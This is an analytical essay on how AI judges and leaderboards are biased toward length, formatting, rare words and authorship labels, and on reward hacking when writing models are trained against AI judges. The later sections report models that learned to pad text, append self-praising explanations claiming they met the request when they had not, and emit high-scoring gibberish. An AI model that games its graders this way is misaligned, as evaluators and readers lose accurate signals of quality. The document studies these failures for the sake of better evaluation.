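AI graders would add to the pressure towards a uniform style if they gave higher marks to machine-like prose. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) report that language models favor their own text when they evaluate writing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, one described by a language model and the other by a person. The models chose the item with the AI description more often than people did. The comparison with people is needed because a judge might prefer AI descriptions simply because they are better written.

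Part of the preference may come from how AI judges react to flawed or informal language. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to 180 student answers. The changes substantially affected two models' marks for essays, even when the prompt told the models to ignore style, but had little effect on marks for mathematics and programming. An applicant whose first language isn't English could therefore get a better mark from such a grader by having a chatbot smooth out the phrasing without changing the content.

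Human graders can also favour AI-written prose if the rubric gives enough points for what AI does well. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature marked 24 AI-written essays and six by schoolchildren. The AI essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the children's 53.4. Nearly half of the gap came from spelling and suitably formal language, on which almost all the AI essays got full marks. The children's essays did as well or better on creativity and natural Korean phrasing, though the markers agreed little about those qualities. Six children's essays are too few to show how children's writing compares with AI writing in general.

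The admissions study offers a rough check on whether its evaluator, GPT-5 mini, favoured AI writing. If GPT-5 mini had overrated AI prose, the officers should have rated AI-written essays lower than human essays that it scored the same. They did not, after the study accounted for their suspicions that essays were AI-written. With only 100 essays, the check could have missed a bias of up to about 0.2 points on the six-point scale.

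### The effect of authorship labels

*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that AI judges favour AI prose. Haverals and Martin took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose the version that better fitted the intended style. Some judges saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones. In a further test, 14 models judged versions written by all 14.

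The table shows how often the judges chose the AI-written version.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's versions | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, versions by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Both people and models preferred whichever text was labeled as human-written, and the label influenced the models about two and a half times as much as it influenced people. The original labels named Queneau, so his fame might have contributed to this preference, but the models showed the same bias when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

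Labels changed how the models applied a strict rule. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose this attempt 29% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written, and one model praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it 39% of the time under the AI label and 18% under the human label, although only about 30 people saw each version of the labels.

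Laurito and colleagues varied the prose and found a preference for AI writing, while Haverals and Martin varied the label and found a preference for text labeled as human-written. These findings are compatible because a judge can respond to both the prose and the label. In the test with 14 models, the AI prose was chosen 54.5% of the time without labels. The average of the results with correct and swapped labels, which roughly cancels out the label's effect, was similar at 52.8%. The AI prose itself therefore had a small advantage of 3 to 5 points over an even split, while the label moved the result by about 13 points in either direction.

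Admissions officers see no labels, but they may suspect that AI wrote an essay, and that suspicion may lower their rating as a label would. An AI grader that receives only the essay and a rubric has less reason to consider authorship, so it could reward an AI-written essay for its polish while a suspicious human reader marks the same essay down. If a university added a detector's verdict to the AI grader's prompt, the grader would have a label too, and might mark down honest applicants whom the detector had wrongly flagged.

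## Chatbot leaderboards that rewarded length and formatting

Public leaderboards rank AI models by how often people or AI judges prefer their answers. Developers advertise high rankings when they launch models, so, like exam candidates, they have reason to find out what earns a high score. On two well-known leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, models scored higher for long answers and for formatting such as bold type and bullet points. Both leaderboards later adopted statistical corrections to remove this advantage.

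### From preferences to rankings

AlpacaEval grades models automatically, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. An AI judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then compares each pair of answers and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so a model as good as the baseline gets 50%.

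Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by people's votes. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie before the site reveals the models' names. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected 240,000 votes after several months, and by February 2026 it had more than 5 million.

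AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but did not adjust for their length, because people had shown a similar preference for long answers. That was reasonable while researchers used it to develop a single model. Once it became a leaderboard, developers could exploit the automated judge's bias much further than they could have exploited a human reader's.

Dubois and colleagues measured this by telling models to answer either "with as much detail as possible" or as concisely as they could without leaving out necessary information. The table shows the win rates in percent, before and after the length correction they later developed.

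| Model | Score | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Original | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

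One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's original win rate by 41 points, with no change to the model. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were level without such an instruction, so Claude's developer could have gained a lead of almost nine points just by asking the model for more detail.

### The length correction

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the tested model and the baseline had written equally long answers. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

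P(tested model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + question term)

The logistic function, which also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term measures how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline. The question term adjusts for some questions suiting the baseline more than others.

The length term is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh is 0 when the answers are equally long and levels off towards 1 as the tested model's answer gets longer, so the first few extra paragraphs count for more than the next few.

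Dubois and colleagues first fit the regression to all the models together to estimate each question's difficulty. They keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model does not change the other models' scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every question and take the average.

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.6 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answers to two questions are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term for each answer is then tanh(1), or 0.76.

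| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.76 |
| Question term | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sum | +0.56 | −0.24 |
| Chance of winning | 64% | 44% |
| Sum without length | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Chance of winning without length | 45% | 27% |

The original win rate of 54% puts the model ahead of the baseline, but the corrected rate is 36%. If the model's answers had been two standard deviations longer instead of one, the correction would have removed a length term of 0.96.

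The correction reversed some rankings on the real leaderboard. An open model called Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM originally had a win rate of 33.2%, more than twice the 15.8% of the June 2023 GPT-4, and its answers were also more than twice as long. After the correction, its win rate was 29.7% and GPT-4's was 30.2%. Open models trained on preferences fell the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with their developers having exploited the length bias, but it doesn't show that any of them did so intentionally.

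The corrected ranking also agreed better with Arena's. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favored long answers, but the improvement suggests that AlpacaEval's judge gave length more weight than they did.

Developers can game any correction they know about. A developer could cut a model's weak answers to a few characters and leave its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict good results at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. They added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small, which hardly affected honest entries and reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

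Length was not the only weakness. In 2024 researchers showed that constant answers, irrelevant to the questions, could win on automatic leaderboards.

### Arena's style control

Four months after Dubois and colleagues published their correction, Arena introduced a similar one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, describes adding four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of each answer and the number of headings, bold passages and lists in it. Each feature gets its own coefficient, just as each model does. A model's score then estimates its strength against opponents whose answers have the same length and formatting.

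Arena divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescales the result so that the four coefficients are comparable. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models were equally strong, a lead of one unit on the rescaled length measure would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

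Formatting appeared to matter more when LMSYS left length out of the regression, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The coefficient for lists was then 0.111.

These modest coefficients changed some models' ranks considerably because many models had nearly equal scores. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Some users had already wondered why a small model like GPT-4o mini ranked so high.

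### When length is quality

As with the caption grades, adjusting for length can also remove credit for quality. If one answer lists all five documents needed for a visa and another lists only three, the first is longer because it is more complete, but the regression may attribute its win to length.

LMSYS acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of length from that of the useful content that made an answer long, because its data come from ordinary use. Its example is a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's length adjustment also applies the same coefficient to every model, whether the model's extra words are explanation or padding. AlpacaEval fits a separate coefficient for each model, which helps only if the judge can tell explanation from padding.

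The experiment with concise prompts is also inconclusive. GPT-4 Turbo lost eight points when told to be concise, even after the correction. Some bias towards length may have remained, or the concise answers may have left out something that users needed. Someone would have to read the answers to find out. A better test would add padding to some randomly chosen answers and useful detail to others, and check which the judge rewards. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

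For now, it is sensible to publish scores both with and without style control, since the gap between them shows how much a model's rank depends on its style. The leaderboard history that Arena released in April 2026 includes both for text, images, search and documents. The right correction may differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

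### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that the public could download.

After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they added the public version to the site. Neowin reported that the public version ranked below competitors that were months old. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark results.

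Two weeks later, Arena extended style control to emoji and tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. When the regression included these features, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

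Whether Meta's tuning was gaming depends partly on what the Arena score is supposed to measure. If it is meant to measure which answer people prefer on first reading, the experimental version was good at that. But a cheerful tone and emoji do not make an explanation clearer or more accurate, and they may become tiresome in daily use. The launch announcement is easier to fault, because it used one model's score to promote another.

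### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint about Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, based on an analysis of 2 million contests involving 243 models. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The main finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" was that some companies tested many versions of a model on Arena under code names and published only the score of the one they released. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4. This is regressional Goodhart, since the highest of many scores is likely to include some luck. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

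LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of this effect. It puts the gain at about 11 points for a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It argues that the gains of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of variation. It also points out that LMArena's testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

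LMArena's reply is convincing about luck, but new votes can't correct for a version that voters consistently prefer for the wrong reasons. If one of the 27 versions uses more emoji and voters like emoji, it will win the private test and keep winning after release. LMArena says any sizeable gain must come from a real improvement in the model, but that is true only if whatever pleases voters counts as an improvement.

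The two sides also argued about who benefits from Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of it, and LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests. The figures differ mostly because LMArena included models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data and code may not be. Singh and colleagues counted those models separately, at 29.7%, so their total for both groups is 38.6%.

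Access to Arena data matters because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish how people would vote. The result still shows that a developer with the data can learn a good deal about what an Arena-style grader rewards.

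### Judges and leaderboards since 2025

Recent studies differ on how much AI judges still favour length. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including the newest models of April 2026. On MT-Bench, an older set of chat questions, every judge had a length bias below 0.011, which is close to zero. Norman rightly warns against generalising from this result; the AI models that marked psychology essays for Cambridge in 2026 did give extra credit for length. Norman also found that simple agreement overstates how well AI judges perform, as correcting for chance lowered their agreement figures on MT-Bench by 33 to 41 percentage points.

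An AI judge that doesn't favour long answers can still judge substance poorly. *Style Outweighs Substance*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete tests of model behaviour and found no correlation. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

Human voters still seem to favour style. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable. In some contests that began as ordinary chats, voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site added both biases to its regression, in the same way as length. The site also removes votes from users with anomalous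 voting patterns.

Arena adopted only some of the reforms that Singh and colleagues asked for. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the leaderboard lists only models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks. If the public version differs from the one Arena tested before release, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule addresses the problem with Llama 4. Arena also marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

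Developers may still test several versions privately, withdraw any of them and keep the scores to themselves. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Arena also gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. According to its *FAQ*, Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI companies, so the companies it ranks are also potential customers.

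Arena has begun to rank models on more than preference. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard has ranked AI agents by signs of success or failure in real work, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. In July, Arena added a ranking that adjusts for factual accuracy. Longer answers can do more to impress voters, but they can also contain more mistakes for a fact-checker to count.

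## GPT models that rated literary nonsense highly

The AI judges on chatbot leaderboards gave extra credit for length, but the answers they judged mostly made sense. Christoph Heilig tested whether GPT models would also give high marks to literary-sounding sentences that mean almost nothing. Heilig, a theologian, leads a research group on early Christian stories at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich, according to LMU's *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025).

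### From a plain scene to nonsense

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report from March 2026 that appeared in The Star, describes Heilig's experiments. Heilig started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then produced increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked GPT models to rate their literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions also borrowed from myth and religion. In one, something bleeds through a "cryptographic hash" and photons whisper prayers.

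Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, then the newest. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning setting on, which makes a model work through a question in writing before it answers. AFP's report doesn't give the scores or the number of repetitions, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The rare words are a more likely cause of the result than a preference for length, because the plain scene has 14 words and the extreme version that AFP prints has only 17. Rare words also helped BABEL's essays fool e-rater, but a GPT model, unlike e-rater, can usually explain what a sentence means.

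Some rise in the ratings would be reasonable, since the original scene is dull. Suppose a careful reader scores five increasingly strange versions at 3, 5, 6, 4 and 1, while an AI judge scores them at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The two agree on the first three, so a test on ordinary prose would not reveal the judge's fault. This would be another case of extremal Goodhart, with unusual wording as the proxy for quality.

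Reasoning didn't help, perhaps because a determined interpreter can find some meaning in almost any odd metaphor. A model that reasons about a sentence at length may supply the meaning that the sentence lacks. Related evidence comes from a benchmark of about 2,500 pairs of stories. Judges that researchers had trained on human preferences picked the preferred story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best untrained model, but the trained judges became less accurate when they were taught to reason in writing.

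### Nonsense in an argument

Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The addition could make the verdict either better or worse.

A grader can be right to lower an essay's score for a stray sentence about photons, because the sentence makes the essay worse. The human raters in Kabra and colleagues' experiment took off marks for irrelevant insertions. But the sentence doesn't affect whether the essay's conclusion follows from its premises, so if a grader is asked only that, any change in its answer is an error.

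An effect that raises some scores and lowers others is also hard to correct. Arena could adjust for length because being longer tended to help an answer. But if a nonsense phrase added a point to half of all arguments and took a point off the other half, its average effect would be zero, and subtracting that average would leave every score wrong by a point.

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told AFP that the effect could leave AI work with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation". He gave the example of journals that use language models to review submissions. A journal can search a manuscript for hidden instructions, but ornate phrasing is visible and breaks no rule.

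### Did AI judges shape GPT-5's prose?

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release. To explain the incoherent metaphors in GPT-5's own stories, he suggested that OpenAI had optimised the model to write what other language models would rate highly, at the expense of coherence for human readers. Claude, another company's model, reportedly praised such prose too.

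If an AI judge in such training gave slightly more credit for unexpected technical terms, the model being trained would learn to use more of them. Nothing in this process checks whether readers can follow the stories unless a person reads them.

Heilig's ratings make this plausible because they show that GPT models overrate such phrases, but they don't show that an AI judge scored GPT-5's fiction in training. OpenAI's training records and saved copies of the model from different stages would be better evidence. If Heilig is right, odd metaphors should become more common from one copy to the next as the judge's scores rise, while human ratings stay flat or fall. The best test would be to train a second copy on human ratings alone and see whether odd metaphors become more common in its writing too. Outsiders can't do any of this because they have access only to the finished model. Researchers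 can watch the process in smaller models they train themselves, but that establishes only that it can happen.

Another possible explanation is temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. A user blamed it in *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. If a model gives "rain" a probability of 90% and "photons" 10%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the new probabilities proportional to the square roots of the old ones, which gives 75% and 25%. Strange words would become more frequent without any change in training. This might explain strange stories, but not why GPT models gave high ratings to strange sentences that Heilig supplied.

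Human taste could also be responsible. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports that readers generally enjoyed AI-written short stories more than human ones, but found them kitschier once the analysis accounted for how readers defined kitsch. Training a model only on people's choices might therefore also produce overwritten prose.

### Goblins

OpenAI has since traced a different oddity in its models' prose to a reward. With GPT-5.1, the models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes this to the training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

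ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. A feedback loop in training then spread the frequent goblin mentions to the other personalities.

This makes Heilig's explanation more credible, because it confirms that a badly chosen reward put a strange figure of speech into GPT-5 series models. It doesn't confirm the part about AI judges. Bogdanovici asks in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* whether the reward came from a judge model, a reward model, human preferences or something else, and OpenAI's account leaves this open.

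### Phrases that later models recognised

After his first experiment, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that somebody at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise the phrases. The phrases may instead have been in the training data of newer models, since his post and the discussion of it were online.

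In either case, recognising a phrase is different from judging it well. A reviewer might even use "literary experiment" as praise.

A tester needs unpublished phrases to find out whether the weakness has gone. Suppose a model once rated 20 published nonsense phrases 8 out of 10 and now rates them 3. If it also rates 20 similar unpublished phrases 3, its judgement has probably improved. If it rates the unpublished phrases 8, it has only learned the published ones. Heilig's later results suggest the second case, because models up to GPT-5.4 still rated nonsense highly. Each new set of phrases stops being useful for this test once the tester publishes it.

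OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured the goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Removing the reward was more important, because filtering by itself would deal only with creatures. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins again. Bogdanovici expects a model that stops mentioning goblins to develop another stylistic marker, which is likely if something in training still rewards quirky metaphors in general.

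A grader could check whether a text makes sense before rating its style. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) includes a prompt that could serve as a template. It tells a DeepSeek model to classify text as coherent or gibberish and to ignore its truth, jargon and rhetoric. The researchers wanted to catch broken output from language models, which is probably easier to spot than pretentious prose.

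Such a check could also reject good writing, because some nonsense has a point. *Drivel-ology* (2025) presents 600 texts in six languages that seem absurd but carry a deeper meaning, and 600 other texts for comparison. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write absurd texts with a deeper meaning, it relied on surface signs such as paradox and an unexpected twist. A judge that looks for the same signs would have trouble telling meaningful nonsense from empty nonsense.

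### Judges from other companies

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Heilig's test on other companies' models since March 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI judges reading ordinary AI-written stories and essays.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with stories by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A panel of AI judges, which included Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, preferred the reasoning models' stories overall. The researchers also used Llama to measure each story's perplexity, or how unpredictable its wording is. A perplexity of 16 means that, on average, the next token was as hard for Llama to predict as a random pick from 16 equally likely tokens.

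| Story written by | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.1 |

The reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs. This is evidence against the idea that AI judges simply prefer familiar text, and it would be consistent with a preference for surprising words. But good writers also avoid predictable words, so the judges may have preferred GPT-5's stories because they were better. Those stories also differed from GPT-4o's in other ways, such as having much shorter sentences.

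In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), language models wrote essays with and without strong encouragement to make an effort, and panels of AI judges rated them. The encouraged essays were 17 words longer on average and had about 10 more rare words per 1,000. Higher ratings were associated with rare words (0.10) almost as strongly as with depth of argument (0.12), and more strongly with length (0.20). Testing whether the judges reward rare words for their own sake would require swapping them into finished essays and changing nothing else, as Bejar's team did with e-rater.

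### Human readers and impressive nonsense

Shevlin agreed that nonsense can disrupt an AI's judgement, but he doubted that people are very different. He told AFP that almost any form of intelligence will have blind spots and biases.

There is good evidence for his view. In a 2015 experiment, psychologists showed people grammatical sentences that a computer had put together from buzzwords. On average, people rated them between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". More recently, the essay *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* criticises a prize-winning short story from 2026 for its "literally nonsensical metaphors". The essayist suspects that AI wrote the story but concedes that people write such prose too.

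Readers may not expect literature to make sense. In a Czech experiment, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers rated poems on how much sense they made. Among the poems written by humans, nonsense poems averaged 1.71 and modern poems 1.61, which was not a significant difference. Readers did notice a difference between the two kinds, because they found the nonsense poems less serious.

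These readers could have admired a poem without thinking it made sense, and the same may be true of a GPT model that gives nonsense a high literary rating. A tester should therefore ask about sense and literary quality separately. Haverals and Martin point out that the meaning of a creative work depends partly on who readers think wrote it, and why. Readers who find whispering photons in a famous poet's book will probably look for a reason, but a teacher who finds them in a history essay will cross them out.

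Experience also seems to make human readers less easily impressed by complex language. In a 2025 comparison of short stories, language models and non-expert readers both rated AI-written stories as more creative than human ones, and both responded to the complexity of the language. Expert readers paid more attention to the complexity of the meaning. This suggests that AI judges resemble inexperienced readers, whereas schools and journals normally try to use experienced ones.

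AFP mentions no human ratings of Heilig's sentences. Researchers could fairly test Shevlin's comparison by giving the same sentences to ordinary readers, trained essay raters and models from several companies.

Even if a GPT model gave undeserved high ratings no more often than the average person, it would be riskier as the only grader. People are impressed by different things, so a second reader has a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. A second copy of GPT-5.4 is likely to have the same weakness as the first, and a writer who finds a phrase that raises the score from one copy can use it on all of them.

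## Training a writing model against an AI judge

Outsiders can't check whether an AI judge shaped GPT-5's stories, but several teams have trained smaller writing models against a judge and published the results. The writing often improves at first, but later the judge's scores keep rising while other measures of quality fall.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the writing model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to make the higher-scored answers more likely and the lower-scored ones less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

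*DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many teams now use. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average score of all the answers to the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a policy writes four stories, which score 4, 4, 6 and 6. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 7, 7, 9 and 9 would give the same advantages, so a judge that adds the same amount to every story's score does no harm. If all four stories get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

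Earlier methods needed a second model to estimate the expected score. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that model is typically as large as the one being trained. GRPO saves memory by estimating it from the group's scores instead.

An advantage applies to the whole answer. If a high-scoring story ends with a paragraph praising itself, training makes that paragraph more likely along with the rest of the story. Over many groups, training has little net effect on features that don't affect the score, because they occur about as often in low-scoring stories as in high-scoring ones. Features that raise the judge's score become more likely, even if readers dislike them.

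### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human readers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then used a small reward model to pick answers or to train the model that wrote them, and used the large one to measure the answers' "true" quality.

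The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. True quality then followed the formula

true quality = d(a − bd)

Here d is the distance from the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number a is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and b determines how quickly further selection uses up that gain. The starting model has a quality of 0. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

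| Distance d | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 5. Further selection lowers it, and at d = 10 the answers are no better than the starting model's. These values only illustrate the shape of the curve. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach d = 5, and the largest test used 60,000, which gives a distance of about 3.2. Training can move a policy much further. Its curve has a slightly different formula, d(a − b log d), but also rises and then falls.

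Larger reward models and more preference data led to better answers. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve answer quality at a given distance from that model, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Normally distributed noise in the small reward model's scores can't explain the fall in quality by itself, because it would only make the gains smaller. But the curve describes how the small model's scores diverge from those of a large reward model, which is itself an imperfect stand-in for human readers.

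### Writing-Zero

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of judge for training a model at Alibaba to write, mainly in Chinese. One was an ordinary reward model, whose score is called a scalar reward. The other compared two texts. It wrote criteria to suit the request, criticised both texts, and then scored each from 0 to 10.

Jia and colleagues first trained the pairwise judge on 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept a critique only if Claude had picked the text that people preferred, whichever text came first. They then trained the judge with GRPO on about 10,000 pairs of texts, rewarding it for giving the preferred text the higher score.

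A pairwise judge needs a reference to compare each text with. The policy writes 16 texts for a prompt, and the training program picks one at random as the reference. A text that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. If 13 or more of the 16 get the same result, the program skips the prompt, since the reference is probably unusually good, unusually bad or full of something the judge overrates. The reference always comes from the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Jia and colleagues call this method bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO).

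The researchers watched for two forms of reward hacking. One was writing longer text, which also raised scores on chatbot leaderboards. The other was adding an explanation after the text of how well it met the request, sometimes when it didn't. The table compares the models trained with each judge with a third model trained only on example answers.

| Training | Mean length | Mean length of explanation |
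|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward, GRPO | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 1,251 | 125 |

Explanations made up 22% of the output from the model trained with the scalar reward and less than 5% of Writing-Zero's. They account for about three-fifths of the difference in length. The rest comes from longer text, which could be padding or useful detail.

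The model from the scalar run also produced gibberish, yet it got the highest score of all on WritingBench, a public benchmark. But it scored well below Writing-Zero on Jia and colleagues' own test, which used a reward model they had trained on human judgements.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
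| Base model, pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, pairwise judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Jia and colleagues treat the 8.87 as inflated, which is reasonable if the text was unreadable. But the scalar reward also scores slightly higher on WritingBench when training starts from a fine-tuned model, and they report no gibberish in that case. Human readers compared answers from that scalar-reward model with Writing-R1's on 166 requests. They preferred Writing-R1's 28 times and the scalar-reward model's 18 times, and called the remaining 120 equal. A lead that small could easily be chance. They preferred Writing-R1 much more clearly over the fine-tuned model without further training, by 47 to 13.

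Training against the pairwise judge improved the writing, but the evidence that it beats a scalar reward comes mostly from another reward model. The two runs also used different training methods, BRPO and GRPO, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the method.

### A more accurate judge can be a worse trainer

The scalar reward model, which led to gibberish when used for training, had looked like the better judge beforehand. On pairs of creative texts, it picked the one people preferred 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge and 50% for guessing.

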